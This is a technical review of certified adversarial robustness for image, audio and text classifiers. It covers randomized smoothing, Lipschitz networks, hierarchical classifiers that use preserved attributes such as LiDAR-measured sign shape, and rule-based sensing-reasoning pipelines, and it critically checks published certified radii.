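Suppose a classifier returns the sign of a feature f with a known γ. Let m(x), the feature's worst-case margin on x, be the smallest value of y · f(x′) over all x′ in S(x). The classifier is right under attack when m(x) is above zero, and γ is the average of m(x) over the data.

For a ±1 feature, rearranging the earlier formula gives a robust accuracy of (1 + γ) / 2, so a γ of 0.8 means 90%. If f can take other values but never exceeds M in absolute value, each robustly correct input adds at most M to the average and every other input adds at most zero. Therefore

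robust accuracy ≥ γ / M

With M = 3, a γ of 0.6 guarantees a robust accuracy of only 20%.

If f has no such limit, a few inputs can dominate the average. Suppose the labels are equally common, the attacker cannot change f at all, and the margin is 100 on a random 2% of inputs and −1 on the rest. The average margin is 2 − 0.98 = 1.02, and the standard deviation of f is about 14.2. After scaling to unit variance, γ is about 0.07, so f counts as robust although its sign is wrong on 98% of inputs. The opposite feature, −f, is right on 98% of inputs under attack, but its γ is about −0.07, so it does not count as robust or even as useful.

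Scaling to unit variance does give one guarantee that needs no limit on f:

robust accuracy ≥ γ²

The attacker may leave x unchanged, so m(x) is at most y · f(x). Therefore, γ is at most the average of |f(x)|, where |f(x)| is replaced by zero for every input that is not robustly correct. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the square root of the share of robustly correct inputs.

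The guarantee is weak for small γ. The linear feature from the earlier example had a γ of 0.4, which guarantees 16%. If its values follow a bell curve within each class, the actual figure is about 68%.

γ is more useful for combining features. The worst case for an average of features is never worse than the average of their separate worst cases, because the attacker has to use the same x′ for all of them. The standard deviation of the average is at most 1, so rescaling it to unit variance can only increase a positive γ. A classifier that averages several robust features is therefore at least as robust, by this measure, as those features are on average.

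γ is an average, so it does not show which inputs are safe. For example, a ±1 feature with a γ of 0.8 is wrong under attack on one input in ten, which could be any of the inputs. Estimates of γ from attacks also tend to be too high, because an attack may miss the worst x′.

Certificates can give a lower bound on γ. If a classifier for a two-label task has a certified accuracy of 90%, its ±1 output is a feature whose γ on the test data is at least 0.8.

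### Provably robust features from the shape of the data

In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) look for provably stable features without first training a robust classifier. They link every pair of points in a dataset that lie within a distance T of each other. They give each point i a number vᵢ, chosen to minimise the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all links. The numbers must have mean zero and their squares must sum to 1, which rules out giving every point the same number.

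The best choice is an eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links. The smallest possible sum is the matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂. The next eigenvalue, λ₃, is the smallest possible sum for a second feature uncorrelated with the first.

If an attacker moves every point by at most ε, the list of feature values moves by an ℓ2 distance of at most

2√2 · √[ (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) ]

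apart from a possible change of sign in the whole list. The plus and minus signs mark the graphs with thresholds T + 2ε and T − 2ε. The attack can change the distance between two points by at most 2ε, so these graphs contain the most and the fewest links that it could produce. The feature is stable if λ₂ hardly differs between them and λ₃ is well above λ₂.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters. Points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, and points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart. With T = 6ε, the graph splits into two separate parts, and the feature takes one value on each. After the attack, distances within a cluster are at most 6ε and distances between clusters are at least 8ε, so the links and the feature do not change. The distances in this data therefore make cluster membership a preserved attribute.

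This guarantee covers the features' stability but not their usefulness. If an attack shifts a unit-variance feature by at most δ on average, then γ ≥ ρ − δ. Garg and colleagues' bound limits δ, but their method doesn't use the labels, so ρ could be zero. They acknowledge that the features aren't guaranteed in advance to contain information about the labels.

They also prove a partial converse. If a dataset has any stable feature, their method finds one too, with a loss of stability that depends on the graph. So if the method fails on a suitable dataset, no feature is stable. The bound is mainly of theoretical interest, because it is often informative only for extremely large datasets.

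The method does separate two concentric spheres in many dimensions, a task known to be hard for ordinary networks. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about r√2 apart. If the inner sphere has radius 1, linking points that are closer than a threshold slightly above √2 connects the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated. Garg and colleagues prove that this separates the spheres almost perfectly, even if an attacker moves points by an eighth of the gap between them. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails because points on the outer sphere are usually closer to the inner sphere's points than to each other.

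The evidence from images is weaker. Garg and colleagues computed 20 features for 11,000 MNIST digits and trained a linear classifier on them. Against large perturbations, one version did better than a small adversarially trained network. But the perturbations were designed to fool that network, because attacking the spectral features directly would have taken too much computation. In another test, on all 45 pairs of digits, they found a correlation of 0.52 between the stability bound and the error of adversarially trained networks under attack, after removing an outlier. The method also needs the distance between every two points, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

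### Certifying a representation

In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify features that a trained network already computes. They work with encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other models can use. Many multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, contain one. A certificate for the encoder could in principle serve every task that depends on it.

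They scale the encoder's output to length 1 and average it over many noisy copies of the image, where randomized smoothing would take a vote. They compare outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. Let s be the average similarity between the encoder's output for a noisy copy and its output for the clean image, and let S = (1 + s)/2. For any perturbation of ℓ2 length up to ε, the similarity between the smoothed output for the attacked image and the original output for the clean image is at least

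2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is larger than ε/σ. S plays the role that the vote share pA plays in randomized smoothing. If σ = 0.5 and s = 0.9, then S is 0.95 and Φ⁻¹(S) is about 1.64. An attack of length 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.75, and an attack of length 0.5 leaves at least 0.48.

Large pretrained encoders react strongly to noise, so Xia and colleagues add a denoiser before the encoder and a small correcting network after it, leaving the encoder unchanged. They tested three encoders on 2,500 ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5. The table gives the radii within which the similarity is certain to stay above 0.5.

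| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius, with added networks | Images certified at radius 0.5, with added networks | Images above 0.5 under attack at radius 0.5, with added networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% | 100% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% | 100% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% | 92.2% |

A similarity of 0.5 says little about the final answer. Encoders such as CLIP can classify an image by comparing its output with the encoded text of each label and choosing the most similar. Xia and colleagues derive how similar the attacked output must remain to the clean one for this choice to stay the same. For the leading label and one rival, the similarity must exceed

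√[ 1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − r)) ]

where a and b are the image's similarities to the two labels and r is the similarity between the labels themselves. Suppose that a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and r = 0.7. The attacked output must then have a similarity above 0.99 to the clean one, and an encoder with s = 0.9 gets no certificate for the label at any radius. Labels get certificates only if the encoder is very stable under noise or the leading label is far ahead of its rivals.

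Even when the certificate extends to the label, it guarantees only that the attacked image gets the label the encoder would have chosen for the clean image. An encoder that returned the same output for every image would have a perfect score of S = 1. Like the spectral method, Feature-Space Smoothing therefore limits how far a feature can move, but experiments are needed to show whether the feature is useful.

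### How far certificates reach

A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which its prediction is both correct and guaranteed not to change within a given radius. Hu and colleagues report some of the highest figures for Lipschitz networks, which can be certified without sampling. The table gives ℓ2 radii on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

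| Dataset and training images | No attack | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images added | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images added | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On the full ImageNet, a network trained for radius 0.14 had 57.0% accuracy with no attack and 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius. A separate network trained for radius 1 had 41.0% accuracy with no attack and 22.4% certified accuracy.

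These radii are very small if the attacker can change the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shifting each of them by two grey levels produces a perturbation longer than 0.42.

Randomized smoothing still certifies more at radius 1 on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues' 2019 classifier reached 37% certified accuracy. But Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a sampling error makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical.

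Larger Lipschitz networks have higher certified accuracy if there is enough training data. On a version of ImageNet with 400 labels, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not help. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a network with 64 million parameters had 45.9% certified accuracy at radius 0.42, while one four times as large had 43.3%. Brau and colleagues cite a study that found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

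Hu and colleagues also train with low-precision arithmetic, and their approximate updates let the weight matrices drift slightly away from orthogonality, which they correct once per epoch. Brau and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant, and therefore the certificate, then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 82.0% at radius 1 and 76.1% at radius 3, compared with 59.4% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested against. These are ℓ1 radii, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values. They are not comparable with the ℓ2 radii behind the much lower results of Hu and colleagues, because an ℓ1 ball contains far fewer images than an ℓ2 ball of the same radius. The method also calculates how noise affects a locally linear approximation of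 the network instead of sampling the network itself, so its certificates are only as reliable as that approximation.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make models secure and may do harm. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example only if the input is unaltered and the prediction is correct. Researchers often describe the radius as such a bound, but the operator of a deployed classifier usually does not know whether either condition holds.

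An adversarial example can have a certificate too. Suppose an image lies 0.5 from the decision boundary, and an attacker moves it 1.5 straight across. The altered image may be 1.0 from the boundary, so it could get a larger certificate than the original. Cullen and colleagues also imagine a base classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 whatever the input. Randomized smoothing would still certify every input at a radius of about 0.67σ.

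They conclude that a certificate does not show whether someone has attacked an input. Brau and colleagues agree that certificates establish stability, not correctness, but they treat this as part of the definition. Certifying correctness would require the true label when the model is in use, and in their view "no current paradigm comes close".

A certificate guarantees more when the defender knows a limit on the attacker than it does alone. Suppose nobody can move an input by more than ε and the defender rejects every input without a certificate of radius ε. The original of any accepted input lies within that radius, so the classifier gives both the same label. An accepted input can therefore get a wrong label only if the classifier was already wrong on the original. Cullen and colleagues grant that the label stays constant under these conditions, but object that it may still be wrong. However,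 the share of all inputs that the defender accepts with a wrong label cannot exceed the error rate on clean data.

In the CIFAR-10 results with generated images, the classifier is wrong on 7.3% of clean images, so at ε = 0.14 the defender accepts at most 7.3% of attacked images with the wrong label. An image with a certificate of 0.28 keeps a certificate of at least 0.14 after the attack, so the defender accepts at least 68.6% of images with the right label. The attacker can force the defender to reject many of the others.

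These guarantees hold only within the limit of 0.14, which few real attackers would respect. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by a single grey level exceeds it. Cullen and colleagues note more generally that current certificates are often too small to rule out imperceptible perturbations.

An attacker may use a different norm from the one in the certificate. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers every ℓ1 attack up to R, but ℓ∞ attacks only up to R/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. Even so, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, converting ℓ2 certificates from Gaussian smoothing in this way can give state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates. Norm-ball certificates generally do not cover rotations and shifts of the whole image, which need certificates designed for them.

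There are two arguments that certificates may do harm. One is that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where there are no adversarial examples and can search elsewhere, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This harm seems modest, since a correct certificate remains correct when the attacker knows it. The other argument is that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other security measures.

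Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but think that overconfidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They also consider the objection that certificates are still research tools for technical users, who can be expected to know their limits, and answer that less technical people will eventually rely on certificates too. Both answers are predictions about people's behaviour, which Cullen and colleagues do not measure. They do cite early research on how explaining the guarantees of differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, affects users' confidence.

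## Can a classifier that checks a preserved attribute earn a larger certificate?

A smoothed classifier's certified radius depends on how far the leading label is ahead of the runner-up in the vote. But if an attacker cannot change a sign's shape, a triangular warning sign can be ruled out as the runner-up to a round speed-limit sign, however many votes it gets. Chandrasekaran and colleagues designed a classifier that first determines a preserved attribute, such as shape, and then chooses only among the labels that fit. This can make the certified radius larger, but the gain depends heavily on how the classifier determines the attribute, and some of the published radii are too large to be right.

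### A root and its leaves

The classifier is a small decision tree. A root classifier first predicts the attribute, for example whether a sign is round, triangular or octagonal. Each value of the attribute has its own group of labels, and no label belongs to two groups. The root passes the input only to the leaf classifier for the chosen group, which returns one of that group's labels.

As long as the root picks the right group, an attacker can only change the predicted label to another in the same group. A stop sign cannot be misclassified as a speed limit sign, but a 30 km/h sign can still be misclassified as an 80 km/h sign because both are round. If a group contains only one label, its leaf returns that label under any perturbation.

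A developer can protect the root either by having it read an input that the attacker cannot reach, such as a second sensor, or by having it read the same input as the leaves and relying on adversarial training or randomized smoothing. To obtain a leaf, the developer can either train a new classifier on the group's labels alone or take a flat classifier, which chooses among all labels at once, and ignore its votes for labels outside the group.

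### Why fewer labels can widen the margin

Let s(l) be the share of votes for label l, and let A be the label with the most votes in the group. A's margin over a set L of rivals is

s(A) − max over l in L of s(l)

Removing labels from L can lower the maximum or leave it unchanged, so the margin never shrinks. The same holds for the smoothing formula, because a smaller runner-up share always gives a larger radius.

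For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and a photograph of a 30 km/h sign gets 60% of its votes for "30", 30% for a triangular warning sign and 5% for "80", the runner-up among round signs. The flat classifier's certified radius is 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.52) = 0.19. If only round signs count, the runner-up's share is 5% and the radius is 0.25 × (0.25 + 1.64) = 0.47.

The certified radius does not change if the runner-up was already a round sign. This was usually the case for the round signs that Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined, and their radii hardly grew. For CIFAR-10, they computed the average radius for every subset of the ten labels, and smaller subsets had larger average radii.

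A newly trained leaf has no such guarantee, because it may distribute its votes differently from the flat classifier. In their tests on individual road signs, retraining raised some radii about twentyfold and lowered many others.

### The weakest part

These radii belong to the leaf. Suppose that an attacker has to move an input x by at least r₁ to change the root's decision, and by at least r₂ to change the answer of the leaf that the root has chosen. A move shorter than both changes neither, so the label stays the same. If r₁ is the smaller distance, a move of that length sends x to a leaf whose labels are all different, and the label changes. If r₂ is smaller, a move of that length changes the leaf's answer while the root's decision stays the same, and again the label changes. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is therefore exactly

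r = min(r₁, r₂)

If certified radii replace the exact distances, the smaller radius is a certificate for the whole classifier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues take the minimum over the root and all the leaves. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because a leaf that does not run cannot affect the answer.

The hierarchy therefore beats a flat classifier on a given input only if both the root and the leaf have a larger radius than the flat classifier does. This is hard when the root reads the same pixels as the leaves. Grouping the labels makes the task easier for only one of the two, because the root has to distinguish easily confused labels if they are in different groups, and a leaf has to if they share one. A root that reads a second sensor avoids this problem because it has information that the pixels don't provide. If the attacker cannot affect that sensor at all, r₁ is infinite and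 the hierarchy's radius equals the leaf's.

### Road signs and speakers

For road signs, the second sensor was LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses to produce a 3D point cloud. Chandrasekaran and colleagues spent about 40 hours cropping and labelling signs in recordings from a car driven around Karlsruhe, which gave them 3,138 signs with both a photograph and a point cloud. The root classifier, trained on the point clouds, identified a sign's shape correctly 98% of the time. The leaves were smoothed image classifiers for the 43 types of sign in a German benchmark.

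Their second task was to identify which of 1,172 people was speaking in a three-second recording. The root was a smoothed classifier that determined the speaker's gender from the same recording. In both tasks, the leaves reused the flat classifier's estimates. The table compares the average certified radius and the certified accuracy for 3,000 inputs from each group.

| Group | Noise σ | Radius, flat | Radius, leaf | Certified accuracy, flat | Certified accuracy, leaf |
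|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round signs | 0.25 | 1.083 | 1.090 | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| Round signs | 1.0 | 2.327 | 2.400 | 31.7% | 35.5% |
| Triangular signs | 0.25 | 1.107 | 1.127 | 71.6% | 76.5% |
| Triangular signs | 1.0 | 2.223 | 2.233 | 20.4% | 32.8% |
| Female speakers | 0.025 | 0.123 | 0.255 | 88.8% | 89.6% |
| Female speakers | 0.1 | 0.261 | 0.569 | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Male speakers | 0.025 | 0.135 | 0.259 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
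| Male speakers | 0.1 | 0.288 | 0.556 | 36.9% | 36.4% |

For road signs, the average radius grew by at most about 3%. Certified accuracy rose more, especially for triangular signs, but a footnote in the paper describes the overall certified accuracy of the two designs as comparable. The table covers only inputs that belong to the leaf's group, so it leaves out the root's mistakes. In use, the root would send about 2% of signs to the wrong leaf, which could then certify a wrong label.

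In a smaller test, they added location as a second attribute. Map data can rule out some signs. For example, a motorway has no stop signs. Restricting the round signs to speed limits in this way increased the certified radius further without reducing accuracy.

The speakers' radii about doubled, a far more striking result. But the weakest-part rule can't be applied without a radius for the gender classifier, and the paper doesn't report one. Unlike the LiDAR root, this root takes as input the recording that the attacker alters, so its radius is finite.

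Some of the average radii are also larger than sampling can certify. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the limit is about 3.8σ. At the lowest noise level, the flat classifier's average radius is 4.3σ for round signs and 4.9σ for female speakers, and the leaf's average for female speakers is 10.2σ. Proving a radius of 10.2σ by sampling would take nearly 10²⁵ noisy copies of a recording, all with the same label. The limit is the same if the estimates are averages of the network's confidence instead of vote shares.

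The speaker results would be doubtful even if the leaves' radii were correct. A smoothed root with the same σ and 100,000 copies could certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, or 0.095 at the lowest noise level. The whole classifier would then have the same limit, which is below the 0.123 reported for the flat classifier.

### Dividing the votes

One step in calculating the leaves' radii may inflate them. Once the flat classifier's votes for labels outside the group are removed, the remaining shares no longer add up to one, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe dividing them by their total before computing the radius. The smoothing formula is not valid for the divided shares, even though the division preserves the order of the labels and the ratios between their shares.

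Suppose that within the group, A has a vote share of 0.1 and B has 0.001, and that all other votes go to labels outside the group. With the original shares, A stays ahead of B within a radius of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.1) − Φ⁻¹(0.001)) = (σ/2)(−1.28 + 3.09) = 0.90σ

After division by the total of 0.101, the shares are 0.990 and 0.010, and the formula gives 2.33σ.

The larger radius is wrong. Suppose a base classifier returns A on a half-space containing 10% of the noisy copies, and B on an opposite half-space containing 0.1%. If an attacker moves x a distance t towards B's half-space, A's share falls to Φ(−1.28 − t/σ) and B's rises to Φ(−3.09 + t/σ). The shares are equal at t = 0.90σ, and beyond that the leaf returns B. At 2σ, where the divided shares still appear to guarantee A, A has 0.05% of the votes and B has about 14%.

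The error is large here because nearly all votes go to labels outside the group. If the group gets 99% of the votes, with 95% for A and 3% for B, division raises the radius only from 1.76σ to 1.81σ. Most photographs of round signs probably resemble this second case, so the error in the road-sign results is likely small.

It is hard to be certain what Chandrasekaran and colleagues did in their experiments. They confirm in the appendices that the published road-sign and speaker results use the division, but they refer only to "probability estimates" and never state outright that these are vote shares. They also say that their procedure can only increase the certified radius, which is true if one divides the final shares but not if one rescales the scores separately for each noisy copy. This supports the reading that the estimates are totals over all the noisy copies. Dividing could also explain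 some of the huge speaker radii. If B gets no votes and the calculation ignores sampling error, A's divided share is exactly 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius. But dividing cannot be the whole explanation, since the flat classifier's radii involve no division and already exceed the limit.

A sound alternative is to recount the votes, with each noisy copy counting as a vote for whichever of the group's labels the network scores highest. Every vote then goes to a label in the group, so the shares add up to one, and the leaf is an ordinary smoothed classifier with fewer labels.

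Recounting does not always increase the radius. In the example of the 30 km/h sign, 35% of the votes went to labels other than "30" and "80". If "30" ranks second on all those copies, the recount gives it 95% and the radius is 0.82. If "80" ranks second on all of them, the recount is 60% to 40% and the radius is 0.13, less than the flat classifier's 0.19. The developer can also leave the shares undivided, which gave the valid radius of 0.47.

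### Attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested hierarchies without certificates, using groups found in the data. On CIFAR-10, a network mostly confused vehicles with other vehicles and animals with other animals, so they split the labels into four non-living and six living classes. On MNIST, they clustered a network's internal activations, which put the digits 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 in one group and the rest in the other. They trained the root and both leaves adversarially. In the tests, the attacker first tried to fool the root with an ℓ∞ perturbation and, if that failed, attacked the leaf.

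| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, flat | 83.68% | 38.77% |
| CIFAR-10, hierarchy | 85.37% | 45.46% |
| MNIST, flat | 98.79% | 87.13% |
| MNIST, hierarchy | 97.51% | 84.72% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose by nearly seven points. Some of this gain may be because the flat network was rather weak, since a published network trained with the same fast method reached 44.72%. The hierarchy also uses three networks instead of one.

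Under attack, the leaf for non-living objects was right on 69.0% of its images and the leaf for living ones on 40.8%, an average of 52.1% over the ten labels. The full hierarchy was right on only 45.5%, because attacks on the root also succeeded.

On MNIST, the hierarchy did worse than the flat network. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded that the clusters were probably a poor choice of attribute, or that some invariances do more harm than good. However, their appendix lists a flat MNIST network with only 82.35% accuracy under attack, which the hierarchy would beat, so the MNIST result is weak evidence either way.

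For CIFAR-10, they later replaced the leaves with smoothed classifiers trained on each group alone, so they didn't have to divide any votes. With σ = 0.5, the average radius rose from 0.93 to 1.09 for non-living objects and from 0.72 to 0.78 for living ones, and certified accuracy rose by five to six points. This is the paper's best evidence that fewer labels give larger certificates. But the root was still an adversarially trained network with no certificate, so the evidence applies only to the leaves, and the complete hierarchy has no certified radius.

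### Whether LiDAR is out of reach

Of these hierarchies, only the road-sign one has a root whose radius might be unlimited, and only if the attacker cannot affect the LiDAR. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this with real signs and a commercial LiDAR. Stickers and changes in lighting left the point clouds unchanged, even though the stickers were far larger than any imperceptible perturbation.

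They also attacked the point clouds directly. Small shifts in the points made a shape classifier mistake signs for triangles in 98% of attempts and for circles in 91%, but for diamonds in only 32%. An attacker would have to change the sign's depth by roughly 1 to 3 centimetres to produce such shifts physically. The researchers thought these changes might be visible and excluded them from the threat model, along with attacks that shine lasers at the sensor.

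Later research has made these exclusions harder to justify. Researchers have used lasers to add false points to LiDAR scans and remove real ones, and have designed physical objects that mislead both a camera and a LiDAR at once. Most of these attacks hide real vehicles and obstacles or create false ones, so they do not directly refute the road-sign result, but they show that adding a LiDAR does not necessarily limit an attacker to the camera.

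The certificate then needs two limits. It might guarantee the label if the pixels change by at most 0.5 and the point cloud does not change at all. If an attacker can alter both, the root needs its own certificate, with a radius measured in movements of points. The root's and leaf's radii are in different units, so combining them requires knowing how difficult each kind of change is for the attacker.

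### Weighted rules instead of fixed routes

A hierarchy cannot recover from an error at its root. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) instead combines the predictions of several models using weighted logical rules. Its system, KEMLP, has a main model for the task, such as detecting stop signs, and auxiliary models that detect related properties such as colour, shape and printed content.

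The rules connecting them come in two forms. A preventative rule states something that must hold if the label is right, for example that every stop sign is an octagon. A permissive rule states something that is enough to establish the label, for example that a sign with the word "STOP" on it is a stop sign. KEMLP adds up a score for "stop sign" as follows:

- the main model adds its weight if it detects a stop sign and subtracts it if it does not
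- each permissive model adds its weight if it detects its property
- each preventative model subtracts its weight if it does not detect its property
- a constant accounts for how common stop signs are.

KEMLP outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Suppose that the main model has a weight of 2, the octagon detector has a weight of 3 and the constant is zero. If an attacker makes the main model classify a rectangular sign as a stop sign, the octagon detector doesn't fire, so the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and KEMLP rejects the label. If a detector for the word "STOP" with a weight of 4 also fires, the total is 2 − 3 + 4 = 3 and KEMLP accepts the label.

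KEMLP learns the weights from a mixture of clean and attacked examples. Let α be the rate at which an auxiliary model fires when it should, and ε the rate at which it fires when it should not. The best weight is at least the logarithm of α(1 − ε) / ((1 − α)ε), using the lowest α and the highest ε across clean and attacked inputs. A detector with α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 gets a weight of at least 4.4, while one with α = 0.6 and ε = 0.4 may get as little as 0.8. A detector that is mediocre on clean inputs can therefore have more influence than an excellent one if attacks degrade it much less.

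Gürel and colleagues prove that accuracy improves quickly as auxiliary models are added. In the simplest case, the main model is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones. There are n permissive and n preventative models, all with the same α and ε on both kinds of input. Accuracy is then at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

With α − ε = 0.5, this is 63% for n = 2 and 99.3% for n = 10.

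But this is a statement about average accuracy, not a certificate, and it assumes that the models make mistakes independently. An attacker who alters one photograph to fool several detectors at once breaks that assumption, and may also push α and ε beyond the values used in the calculation.

They tested KEMLP on 12 types of German road sign. The adversarially trained network in the table was trained against attacks of 16 grey levels.

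| ℓ∞ attack, grey levels | Ordinary network | Ordinary network with rules | Adversarially trained network | Adversarially trained network with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.3% | 84.5% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% | 78.6% | 91.6% |
| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 85.6% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% | 19.6% | 32.6% |

The rules also helped against artificial fog, snow and distortion, though they weren't designed for those attacks. On 40 stop signs with digitally added stickers, the rules raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 5% to 87.5%.

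These attacks targeted only the main model, because parts of KEMLP lack the gradients that the standard attack needs. They therefore tested the auxiliary models only on perturbations designed to fool a different network. Gürel and colleagues also attacked a substitute network trained to imitate all of KEMLP, but such attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. Accuracy could be much lower than in the table if an attacker deliberately targeted the octagon detector.

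### Certifying sensors and rules together

*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) computes certificates for such a system. Its sensors are neural networks that each estimate the probability of one statement, such as "this is a cat" or "this is an animal". A reasoning component then uses logical rules to combine the estimates.

The certificate has two stages. The first uses randomized smoothing to limit how far an attack can change each sensor's output. If p is the smoothed sensor's output, an attack of length C changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most C/σ in either direction, the same limit as for a vote share.

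In the second stage, the developer finds the lowest and highest probabilities that the reasoning component could output when every sensor stays within its range. If both are on the same side of one half, the answer is certified.

The usual reasoning component is a Markov logic network, which gives a weight to every combination of true and false statements and lowers the weight of those that break a rule. Suppose that p₁ is the cat sensor's output and p₂ the animal sensor's, and that a cat that is not an animal has its weight divided by 20. The probability of a cat is then

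p₁q / (p₁q + 1 − p₁), where q = p₂ + (1 − p₂)/20

For a photograph of a car, let p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.1. An attack of length σ could raise p₁ to 0.56, so the cat sensor alone has no certificate at that radius. The same attack could raise p₂ to 0.39 at most. Even if both sensors reach these limits, the final probability of a cat is 0.35, so the rule does have a certificate at that radius.

This calculation is conservative, because one perturbation may not be able to push both sensors to their limits at once. It is also difficult for larger networks. Yang, Zhao and colleagues prove that certifying the reasoning component is at least as hard as computing its output. For general Markov logic networks, computing the output is a counting problem believed to be harder than NP-complete problems, so they assume a network small enough for exact computation.

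Even then, the worst case is hard to find, because the output is a fraction. The numerator is the total weight of the combinations in which the answer is true, and the denominator is the total weight of all combinations. They get an upper bound by letting the attacker choose different sensor changes for the numerator and the denominator. To tighten it, they add a term for each sensor, equal to zero when the two choices agree, and search for the multipliers on these terms that give the lowest bound. Any multipliers give a valid bound, so the certificate is still valid if the search is incomplete, though smaller. For Bayesian networks shaped like binary trees, they compute the exact worst case.

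Their image test used 18 kinds of primate and seven broader categories, such as "ape" and "monkey", with one sensor for each. Examples of the rules are that a gorilla is also a great ape and that nothing is both a monkey and a lemur. The next table shows the share of predictions that were both certified and correct at σ = 0.5, for the sensors with rules and for a single smoothed model without them.

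| Share of sensors attacked | With rules, radius 0.5 | Without rules, radius 0.5 | With rules, radius 1.0 | Without rules, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.9% | 47.6% | 73.1% | 16.8% |
| 20% | 74.1% | 47.5% | 52.9% | 16.2% |
| 30% | 69.1% | 47.4% | 43.5% | 16.1% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 46.4% | 26.2% | 15.8% |

The large gains depend on the assumption that an attacker can alter the inputs of only some sensors. The tests attack at most half of the 25 sensors, chosen at random. The untouched sensors therefore act as preserved attributes, and much of the gain in the first row comes from the 90% of sensors that the attacker leaves alone. But all 25 sensors receive the same photograph, so anyone who changes its pixels changes the input of every sensor. The results would be more relevant to a system whose sensors are physically separate.

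A second test did attack every sensor. The sensors were language models that extracted share prices, percentage changes and the direction of the change from stock news, and the rules required these to agree arithmetically. When an attack lowered each sensor's confidence in its first choice by 0.5, 100% of answers were certified and correct with the rules and 94.7% without them. At 0.9, the figures were 58.8% and 38.4%. However, Yang, Zhao and colleagues tested only the reasoning stage, because they changed the confidence values directly and did not calculate how much rewriting of an article would cause such a change.

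Some figures are also hard to reconcile. The share of answers that are certified and correct can never exceed clean accuracy, but without rules, the stock-news system has a clean accuracy of 91.3% and a certified share of up to 99.7%. The two numbers must come from different sets of examples or different ways of counting, so comparing them is unsafe.

*CARE* (2022) trains a graph neural network to approximate the Markov logic network, which takes less computation than exact reasoning. This allowed the use of more rules, larger image datasets and a PDF malware dataset. *CARE* reports significantly higher certified robustness than earlier certified defences.

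### When an extra sensor hurts

Adding a sensor also gives the attacker another target. For a photograph of a cat with p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.9, an attack of length 0.75σ can lower the cat sensor's output no further than 0.54, so that sensor alone has a certificate. But the same attack could also lower the animal sensor's output to 0.70. If both outputs fall that far, the final probability of a cat is 0.45, so the photograph loses its certificate under the same rule that protected the photograph of the car.

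The rule does not identify which sensor is wrong. If the cat sensor outputs 0.8 and the animal sensor 0.1, the attacker may have raised the first or lowered the second, and the system returns a cat probability of 0.37 in both cases. That output is justified only if the animal sensor is harder to fool. A developer who adds a rule is therefore judging which sensor deserves more trust, much as the designer of a hierarchy does when choosing the root.

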